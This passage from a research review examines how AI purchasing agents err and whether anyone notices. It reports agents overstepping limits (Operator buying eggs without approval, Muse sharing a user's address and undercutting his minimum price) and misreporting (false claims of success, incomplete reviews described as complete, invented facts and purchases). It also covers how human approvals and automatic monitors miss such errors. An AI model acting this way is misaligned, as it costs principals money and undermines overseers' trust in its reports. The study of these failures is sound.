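Labeling a failure also doesn't establish its cause. Pitre and colleagues found that after a premature consensus, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.79 times as often as in comparable debates without a premature consensus. But a premature consensus was also more likely after agents ignored a tool's result. Either error may lead to the other, or a hard question may lead to both, and Pitre and colleagues don't claim to know which. Finding the agent responsible for a failure is a separate, difficult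 problem.

Experiments that change one thing at a time, like the studies with deliberate faults, can show what causes some failures. Pitre and colleagues also made such comparisons. Giving agents access to supporting documents reduced the failure rate on two collections of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. So missing evidence caused many of the failures, which counting labels alone couldn't have shown.

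The most serious gap for purchases is that none of the three collections consists of transactions between agents with different principals. The agents in a debate all try to find the same right answer, and the teams that write software work for one user. These agents have no reason to keep a budget secret, and no counterparty whose price list they can't see. Researchers can also check their results against an answer key or a program's tests, but a booking for 620 euros reported as "booked within budget" would look like a success in its trace unless the researcher also knew what the principal had wanted.

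## Real purchases, markets and reported incidents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experimental market for real goods that the company ran for a week in December 2025 among employees of its San Francisco office. The researchers asked the employees beforehand what they wanted to buy and sell, and afterwards what they thought of the deals. Most other evidence on real transactions comes from press reports about single purchases or sales that went wrong.

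### A market for employees' belongings

Each of the 69 participants had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude, the company's model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic based each agent's instructions entirely on that interview.

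The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the office's messaging service. Software chose agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents wrote in ordinary language, without a negotiation protocol, and never asked the people they acted for to approve anything. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way outside an experiment. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants then met to exchange the goods.

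Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants could follow Runs A and B on Slack, but they didn't know how the runs differed or which one was real. Anthropic revealed that it was Run A after they completed a survey. All 186 deals come from that run, so nobody lost money because of the weaker model.

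### What the weaker model cost

Anthropic randomly assigned models to people in Runs B and C, so it could estimate the effect of the model separately from differences between people. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
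|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price estimates come from a statistical model of all 782 deals in the four runs:

price = item effect + run effect + 2.68S − 2.45B

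S is 1 if the seller's agent ran on Opus and 0 if it ran on Haiku, and B is defined the same way for the buyer's agent. The item effect accounts for price differences between items, such as a snowboard and a book, so the comparison depends on the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. By this formula, an item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus, so people lost money when the other side had a better agent. The formula gives almost the same price when both agents run on Haiku as when both run on Opus.

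Some differences were much larger. The same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Anthropic cautions that the agents' choice of deals wasn't random, so the formula may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

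A difference of $2.68 is substantial relative to the median price of $12 across all runs, but it is still a small amount of money. Participants in the real run sold an average of 2.7 items each and bought as many. At those volumes, using the weaker model for both buying and selling would cost a participant about $14, not counting the deals it failed to make.

How participants told their agents to bargain seemed to matter less. Some wanted to be friendly to their colleagues, while others told the agent to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. These results conflict somewhat with the experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which the outcome depended on who wrote the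 instructions. But with only 69 participants, Anthropic could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals but didn't seem to notice.

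These averages are weaker evidence than they appear, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 1 means unfair to the seller and 7 means unfair to the buyer. If Haiku sells a bike for one person at too low a price and buys a lamp for another at too high a price, the deals might get a 2 and a 6. The average is 4, although both people noticed that they had done badly.

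A question about the complete results is more informative. Participants saw what their agent had bought and sold in all four runs and ranked the results from best to worst, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 69 participants, 61 reached this question, and 28 of those had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Seventeen of these 28 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

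If people had no preference between the two models' results, a split at least this uneven would occur 34.5% of the time. But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Opus runs from about 42% to 76%. The survey therefore can't show whether people don't notice the difference or notice it fairly often.

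The 11 who preferred Haiku's result also may not have overlooked anything. The agents bought and sold different items in each run, so a participant might reasonably prefer getting a book they wanted to earning another $10 for an old bike.

Participants had more information than a principal normally would. Someone who knows only that their bike sold for $38 can't tell that a different agent would have got $65, so a disadvantage of this size should be even harder to notice in ordinary use. But the participants had little reason to look closely. They were volunteers from the company that makes the models, they were trading with colleagues, and three of the four results had no consequences. People selling a car would probably check the price more carefully. The study is good evidence that a weaker agent can get worse terms without its principal complaining, but it can't show how often this would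 happen with larger sums or with people who don't work at an AI company.

### A second snowboard and an invented move

As in the simulations, a worse bargain isn't necessarily a mistake. Anthropic gives no count of the deals that involved a misunderstanding or broke a participant's limits, but it describes a few odd cases.

One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews were short and often produced little detail, so the agent probably didn't know about the first snowboard. The two agents may have understood each other, and reading back the item and price would not have revealed the problem. The buyer's agent could have avoided the purchase by asking its principal, but the experiment didn't allow that.

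In another case, an agent offered a free day with its principal's dog. Another employee's agent explained a late reply by saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place", but it had made up the move. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online instead of acting as an AI agent. This is role confusion, although the agent didn't switch sides as the buyers did in the echoing experiments. The invention did no harm, and the two employees went ahead with the visit. If the agent had invented a fact about an item's condition, the other side might have paid more.

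Some behaviour looks like an error when the agent is in fact following instructions. One agent's principal told it in the interview to buy itself something for under $5. The agent then offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that they were a gift for itself. A researcher who saw only the trace would probably conclude that the agent had drifted from its task.

### Paying too much within the limit

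The MACH Alliance, an industry group, found a similar problem with unnoticed overpayment in a simulated purchase. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype in which an invented retailer's agent negotiates with several suppliers' agents to buy 100 tents. The buying agent may pay up to $94 per tent and must keep this limit secret.

In an early version without a competitive supplier, the buyer paid an average of $91.88 per tent and the full $94 in three of 20 runs. Each of these runs ended in a valid deal within the mandate, so an observer watching only one would have seen nothing wrong. The group found the pattern by repeating the negotiation, just as Anthropic needed parallel runs to detect the disadvantage of a weaker model.

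The group also found that the buying agent has to wait for every supplier's final answer. Otherwise, the order goes to whichever acceptable supplier replies first, the same bias Bansal and colleagues found in their simulated market. In the standard run, waiting let the buyer choose an offer of $91.68 over one of $92.24, which saved $56 on the order.

These figures come from the group's own account of its prototype, and they depend heavily on how it programmed the suppliers. When it later had language models play the suppliers, five identical runs all ended at the supplier's lowest price, because the suppliers had no reason to walk away. The prices therefore can't predict what agents would pay in real trade, but they illustrate how an agent can waste money without breaking a rule.

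### Eggs for $31.43

Press reports describe clearer breaches. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) recounts how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services that had his credit cards saved, but he didn't ask it to buy anything.

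Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to the delivery service Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and Operator ordered a dozen eggs through Instacart for $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase a few minutes later, when his credit card app alerted him. Operator also reported the purchase, but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page partly hid the fees.

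No other agent was involved. Operator may have misinterpreted "find" to include buying, or it may have understood the request and pressed the wrong button while checking the total. Either way, a separate safeguard should have prevented the purchase, since the agent should ask for approval before it submits an order, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally" didn't ask for confirmation. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases, though it didn't give a number.

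Fowler caught another misreading before it cost him anything. He had asked Operator for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The low price made him suspicious, so he checked the page and saw that Operator had missed a minus sign. The plan cost $13 less than his current $68. When he asked for the price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and also found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

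### A keyboard buyer at the door

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. As Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains, Muse is supposed to ask for approval before more sensitive actions, but can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives worried that people who had to approve every small step would start approving them automatically.

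Later that month, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup, all without his knowledge.

Screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show that Robb had listed the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. The buyer therefore knew something was wrong well before Robb, who found out late that night when Muse told him about the failed pickup. The buyer appears to have negotiated without an agent.

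TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes Muse's report, in which Muse admitted that its automatic replies had claimed Robb was home when it couldn't verify this. Muse was fairly candid with Robb, but told him only after the buyer had driven for half an hour and left. The honest report let Robb change his instructions for the next sale, which a message such as "pickup arranged" would not have prompted him to do.

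Robb later learned that Muse could disclose his address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first gave it access to his Marketplace profile. He had assumed that it would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* suggests that the problem was the difference between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. If so, Robb and Muse started with different understandings of what Muse was allowed to do, and even clear messages afterwards could have left that difference unresolved. Mint and NDTV Profit caution that the screenshots don't establish why Muse acted as it did.

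A second error is easier to classify. Robb had set a minimum price for another item, and Muse apparently told a buyer that he would accept $100 less than that. Meta acknowledged the mistake to the Associated Press but didn't explain it. If Muse made that offer, it broke a limit stated as a single number, and recent models almost always obeyed such limits in TERMS-Bench. Possible causes include a lost instruction or a mix-up between two listings. The published account omits whether the buyer accepted the offer and who noticed the error.

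### Double bookings, missing budgets and purchases that never happened

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes a case much like that of the payment agent that pays the hall's invoice twice. This account relies on Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote and published without a person reading it first, so it may contain errors. According to the summary, a journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a hotel in Santa Monica. Muse said that the payment had failed and that it hadn't charged the card, but the payment had gone through.

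The journalist noticed the charge and showed Muse a screenshot. Muse then produced a confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff had to cancel one of the rooms to avoid an additional charge of $408 plus taxes and fees. If this account is right, Muse understood the request but carried it out incorrectly, and made the failure worse with a false report.

In another case, the instructions seem to have left out the budget. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a technology company founder told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The agent came from Tasklet, whose founder told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. The article doesn't specify when the man discovered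 the price, whether he had to pay it, or whether the other side also used an agent.

As far as the report shows, the agent achieved the goal it was given. A person arranging the same thing would probably have asked before accepting a price of $30,000, even without a stated budget, because most people would assume that the person they act for wants to know about such a sum. A fixed spending limit would also have caught this request, but only if the founder had thought to set one for a task he may not have expected to cost anything.

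Agents also report purchases that never took place. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, covers more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. Some had received messages about orders they hadn't placed. One employee, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received balances for two bank accounts along with his usual fishing weather update. Employees feared that Muse was mixing up users' accounts, but Meta said the model had hallucinated, or invented, the content of many of these messages. It called the examples isolated incidents.

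Someone who sees only the agent's report can't tell an invented purchase from a real one. They may cancel a real order because of the invented one, or wait for a parcel that isn't coming. The employees noticed because the messages had nothing to do with anything they had asked for. An invented delivery date for a real order would have been much harder to spot.

The same investigation reported that, according to an employee, Muse had booked a nonrefundable Airbnb stay without permission (quoted in a social media post by Waldvogel, 2026). The quoted sentence doesn't include the employee's original request or how the booking was discovered, so it's unclear whether the cause was a misunderstood instruction, a missed approval or something else.

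### Agents with email and control of a computer

*Agents of Chaos* examines false reports more closely, because the researchers ran the agents themselves. They gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and control of a virtual computer, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then interacted with them for two weeks, often trying to make them fail.

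In one case, an agent was supposed to protect confidential information but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its entire email client instead, without properly checking whether the information was gone. In other cases, agents reported that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The researchers could compare these reports with the actual state of the computers, but a principal with only a chat window can't. A message such as "deleted" closely resembles "booked within budget" in the hall example.

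The agents also asked their owners for detailed instructions quite often, even when told to work independently, whereas models in some experiments rarely asked for clarification. Both findings could be true, because an agent may ask about routine steps and still take a drastic one without asking. The researchers think the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

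The researchers were looking for failures, so the study can't show how often failures occur in normal use. Several of its cases also involve impersonation or other attacks. Agents did interact, and unsafe practices spread between them, but the study didn't measure how often two agents misunderstand each other in a purchase.

### What incident reports leave out

Calculating an error rate requires the number of tasks as well as the number of errors. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* cites an estimate of 1.8 million daily Muse users in October 2026, but many of them may never have asked it to buy anything. If one user in a thousand had it make a purchase on a given day, there would be 1,800 purchases a day, or 54,000 in 30 days. If 1% went wrong, there would be 540 errors, and if 0.01% did, there would be about five. The few cases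 reported in the press are compatible with both rates, because nobody knows what share of errors becomes public.

Several reports can also describe the same case. At least six of the articles that mention Muse tell the story of Robb's keyboard, and most of them rely on his posts. Details change in the retelling, as they did in the translation relays. The Indian Express, for instance, says that Muse gave the address to a seller, although Robb was the seller. The AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page lists the egg purchase as an incident of 7 February 2025, based on a single report. Such databases make cases easier to find, but another listing isn't necessarily independent evidence.

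The people in these stories aren't typical users, either. Fowler and the hotel guest were journalists testing a product, and Robb reviews technology for a living. They were more likely than most people to watch for errors and publish what they found. Someone who pays $12 too much for groceries may be annoyed but not report it, and a company that loses money through its own purchasing agent has good reasons not to publicise it.

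A card alert revealed the error to Fowler and an angry buyer revealed it to Robb, but other errors leave no obvious sign. BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*, which retells another Reuters report, describes an employee who had Muse watch websites for tickets that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing a page after about 15 minutes and quietly ignored other errors. A user who didn't check might conclude that no tickets had become available.

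Payment records don't reliably show how often agents buy the wrong thing. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that banks may treat an agent's mistaken purchase as authorised because the customer gave the agent permission to spend, so these purchases may never appear in statistics on unauthorised payments. A shop's returns data might include some of them, but customers also return items that are the wrong size or that they no longer want.

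Tests can provide the missing denominator, though for a different kind of task. Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026), a Hungarian report that relays an AOL article, says that the payment company Visa tested 22 models and that they failed almost 43% of its shopping tests. In 54% of the failures, the model recommended a product that didn't meet the customer's needs, so about 23% of all tests ended in an unsuitable recommendation. Even the best models failed almost a fifth of the tests. These figures can't be used as an error rate for agents that buy, because they are third-hand, they come without the test questions, and a recommendation isn't a purchase.

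The consumer cases also contain little evidence about misunderstandings between agents, because none of the accounts identifies an agent on the other side of the transaction. Fowler's agent used a website, Robb's wrote to a buyer who turned up in person, and the hotel booking went wrong at the payment stage. Among these cases, Project Deal is the only real market where agents represented both sides, but Anthropic didn't ask the two agents in each deal what they thought they had agreed to.

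## Evidence on who notices the errors

A card alert exposed the egg purchase within minutes. Without such an alert, the agent, the person it acts for, or a program that reviews the agent's work has to find the error by checking. Researchers have tested all three kinds of checking, mostly on customer service and programming tasks rather than on deals between agents.

### Agents that report success

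In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. Eight models acted as the service agent, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program graded each run by comparing the company's final database with the correct one, so the grade didn't depend on what the agent wrote. Advani then counted how often an agent that had failed still told the customer it had done the job.

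| Field | Runs | Failed runs | Failed runs with a report of success | Reports of success that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The last column matters most to a customer, who sees the report but not the database. It assumes that every successful run ended with a report of success.

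GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its written reasoning in these runs, Qwen tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Advani counted a report as false if the closing message of a failed run contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set". Human labels agreed with this method in 91.5% of a sample of 200. But some of the reports may have been partly true. An agent that cancels the right flight but refunds the wrong amount fails the task, yet can truthfully write that it cancelled the flight.

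The rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer could check the result independently and so expose a false claim before the conversation ended. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only one of the three fields that worked this way and it also differed from the others in other respects.

Older models did worse on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps for email, payments and shopping. Agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, agents recorded 75.8% as "success". These figures exclude two agent designs that always recorded success.

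Recent models also misreport long, tedious jobs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, five collections of files to review, one of them for a security audit of billing software. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though all the files fit into the model's input.

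Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% were described as complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and only 19.6% disclosed it. The share that misled the reader ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their readers at least knew this.

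When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, more runs covered every file, but the reporting did not improve. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete hid the fact that files had been missed. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

These rates don't apply to all tasks, because the researchers designed the jobs to require thorough reading after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They suspect that training rewards convincing reports more than finished work, but they didn't test this. They count a claim as false if the agent's own record contradicts its report, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

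The hall booking would pass that test, because "booked within budget" matches how the buying agent read the offer. An agent can find an unread file by checking its log, but it would find the 120 euros only by doubting a phrase it thought it had understood.

### Completed tasks that broke the rules

A run can also end in the right state after the agent has broken a rule or misinformed the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checked for this in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. To count as compliant, an agent had to follow the company's policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, avoid claiming actions it hadn't taken, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

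| Model | Retail: completed | Retail: completed and compliant | Airline: completed | Airline: completed and compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and field, 27% to 78% of completed tasks contained at least one violation. Mistral often invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something, got the customer's confirmation and then didn't do it.

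The violations vary in severity, since a run is disqualified for a forbidden payment but also for one wrong sentence about a refund rule. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 violations it flagged in completed airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. That check could catch false alarms but not violations that GPT-5 missed, so the true rates could be higher.

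### What approval rates can show

Real users catch some false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. Developers corrected the agent or objected to its work in 16,118 episodes, and in 22.58% of these the agent had misreported the status of its work. Only 9.33% of all episodes ended in a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the developer.

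Agents may catch more of their own errors than these figures include, because an episode enters the data only if the developer objects. The figures omit mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, as well as false reports that the developer believed.

Some software asks the user for permission before an agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The company concludes that many users approve them by reflex, which its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

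The rate alone can't show that. Let b be the share of requests that deserve rejection, c the share of those that the user rejects, and f the share of harmless requests that the user rejects by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f

If 3% of requests are bad and a careful user rejects exactly those, the approval rate is 97%. It is also 97% for a user who rejects 3% of requests at random without reading any. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

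Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, so the same people do object when they have something substantial to judge. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. The 97% figure excludes many actions, because users can exempt commands from the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

To learn whether people read the requests, a researcher has to measure c directly by planting a bad one. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

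This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, but the testers might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. A principal might notice more errors in purchase requests, because "pay 620 euros" is easier to understand than a line of code, but she would still have to remember that her limit was 500.

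As users gain experience, they seem to let coding agents act without individual approval more often, but also to interrupt them more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the coding agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

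Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is sensible if errors are visible while the agent is acting, but it does little against a misread offer, because the conversation looks normal until the person is billed.

### People who check the result

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people find errors when they can see the finished work. Thirty-six participants completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, which passed the available checks, and were still highly confident.

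Many of these participants did check, but with generic tests that couldn't reveal the defect. A principal could do the same with the hall booking by confirming the date, the address and her name, which are all correct, without comparing the total with her limit. Some participants produced evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised a web-browsing agent. Person and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to a shopping cart, and 10 of 12 wrong when working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In the failed pizza order, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart contained only two.

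The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster (Hedges' g = −0.65, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who are confident in the agent have less reason to check its work again.

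Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. They also cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The amount of checking an agent needs therefore depends on more than its error rate. It probably also depends on how well the agent identifies which of its results are doubtful.

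### Automatic reviewers

Language models that check an agent's work can also be misled by a confident claim of success. Advani had five language models read customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. He scored them by how often they rated a false success as more likely to be a failure than a real success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and giving that model the full description of the correct outcome didn't help.

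The judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence of success. They treated agents that admitted failure as more suspect than agents that falsely claimed success. All five judges are older models, so current models may do better.

A simple program trained on word patterns in labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks. Training it on airline runs and testing it on retail runs, or the reverse, lowered its score to about 0.67. It detects the typical wording of a false report in a familiar setting, but it cannot check whether 620 exceeds the budget.

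Advani also reports that this program caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is misleading because the printed rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 don't have this problem, so the program probably was better, but by much less than the gap between 72% and 13% suggests.

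Automatic checks look stronger when the danger is visible in the action itself. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%) and missed the other 11%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The human testers added little to the automatic check. They rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have rejected about 16. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for the testers to recognise too.

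### Which agent, and at which step

Failure attribution means finding where a run went wrong, once somebody knows that it failed. The Who&When dataset from 2025 was an early test of this. For each failed run, it includes the task, the full history, the correct answer, and labels for the agent and the step that caused the failure (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models' performance at finding the step as near random.

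Finding the right step is harder than finding the right agent, partly because there are more steps. In a run with four agents and 40 steps, guessing at random gives a 25% chance of naming the right agent and a 2.5% chance of naming the right step. Only one agent acts at each step, so anyone who finds the right step also has the right agent, but someone can name the right agent while having the wrong mistake in mind.

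The larger difficulty is that the error may become visible long after it happened. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have saved the run, and looks for the earliest one. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τᵢ is the run as it would have continued after a correction at step i, the decisive step is

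i* = the smallest i for which Z(τᵢ) = 0

The record of a failed run doesn't show what would have happened if one step had been different. A reviewer has to imagine how the other agents would have reacted, or rerun the system from that step, and the rerun might succeed or fail by chance.

In the hall example, the money is lost at the payment, but any of several earlier corrections would have prevented the loss. The payment agent could have received the limit, or the buying agent could have asked about the charges. The earliest correction would have been for the hall's agent to write "620 in total". By this definition, the hall's agent made the decisive error, although it used the hall's normal wording and the principal would probably blame her own agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that the poor results come from insisting on a single cause when several answers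 are reasonable. That explains part of the difficulty, but a reviewer would still have to work out which corrections would have changed the outcome.

Newer datasets avoid disputes over what caused a failure by creating the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent systems. Its developers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they know which step was responsible. This makes the labels much more reliable, but the dataset favours failures with a single cause and leaves out errors that the agents repaired.

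Step accuracy also depends on which answers count as correct. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that accepts any step within a fixed distance of the right one. With a distance of two, five of the 40 steps usually count as correct, so random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. For one debate system, *BLADE* (2026) accepts any turn by the right agent in the right round, because the labels aren't more precise. *BLADE* also withholds the correct answer to the task in its tests, which is closer to real use. Percentages from different studies of failure attribution are therefore hard to compare.

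All these methods start from a run known to have failed. They could help a developer who has received a complaint about the hall, but not a principal who believes her booking went well.

### Why a bad purchase stays hidden

The best-measured reason errors go unnoticed is that the agent's report sounds plausible. The measurements come from customer service, file reviews and programming, and the rates could be quite different for purchases between agents.

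A receipt also doesn't show the offers that the agent refused or never requested. If the buying agent turned down a hall at 450 euros because it misread the date, the principal sees only the booking at 500 euros. Project Deal and the simulated tent purchases didn't measure how often misunderstandings lead agents to refuse better offers.

Small losses are hard to separate from normal variation in prices. Suppose an agent overpays by an average of x, and the prices of comparable purchases vary with a standard deviation of s. For the average loss to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the principal needs about

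(2s/x)² purchases

If x is 2 euros and s is 10 euros, that is 100 purchases, and she must already know the normal price. The repeated runs of Project Deal and the tent simulation measured such losses.

The counterparty may notice the error first and have no reason to mention it. The hall gains nothing by asking whether the principal meant to pay 620 euros. The man who drove to buy a keyboard complained because the mistake wasted his evening. If counterparties generally behave this way, most errors that come to light will be ones that hurt the counterparty, while errors that benefit it stay hidden. This conclusion rests on incentives and a few cases rather than a measured rate.

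The later an error comes to light, the more it can cost. Wang and colleagues include the delay before detection among the useful measurements for long runs. For repeated purchases, the loss grows in proportion to it:

loss = purchases per day × loss per purchase × days until discovery

If a company's agent makes 20 purchases a day and overlooks a 3-euro fee each time, the company loses 1,800 euros in 30 days. For a single booking, the cancellation deadline matters more. If the hall allows free cancellation for 48 hours and the principal reads her bank statement at the end of the month, she will notice the extra 120 euros too late to cancel for free.

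## Ways to prevent, catch and reverse errors

Someone could have stopped the hall's extra 120-euro charge when the agents exchanged terms, when the buying agent was about to accept, or when the payment agent paid. Once the free cancellation period has ended, the principal depends on the hall's goodwill or the law.

### Terms in fields

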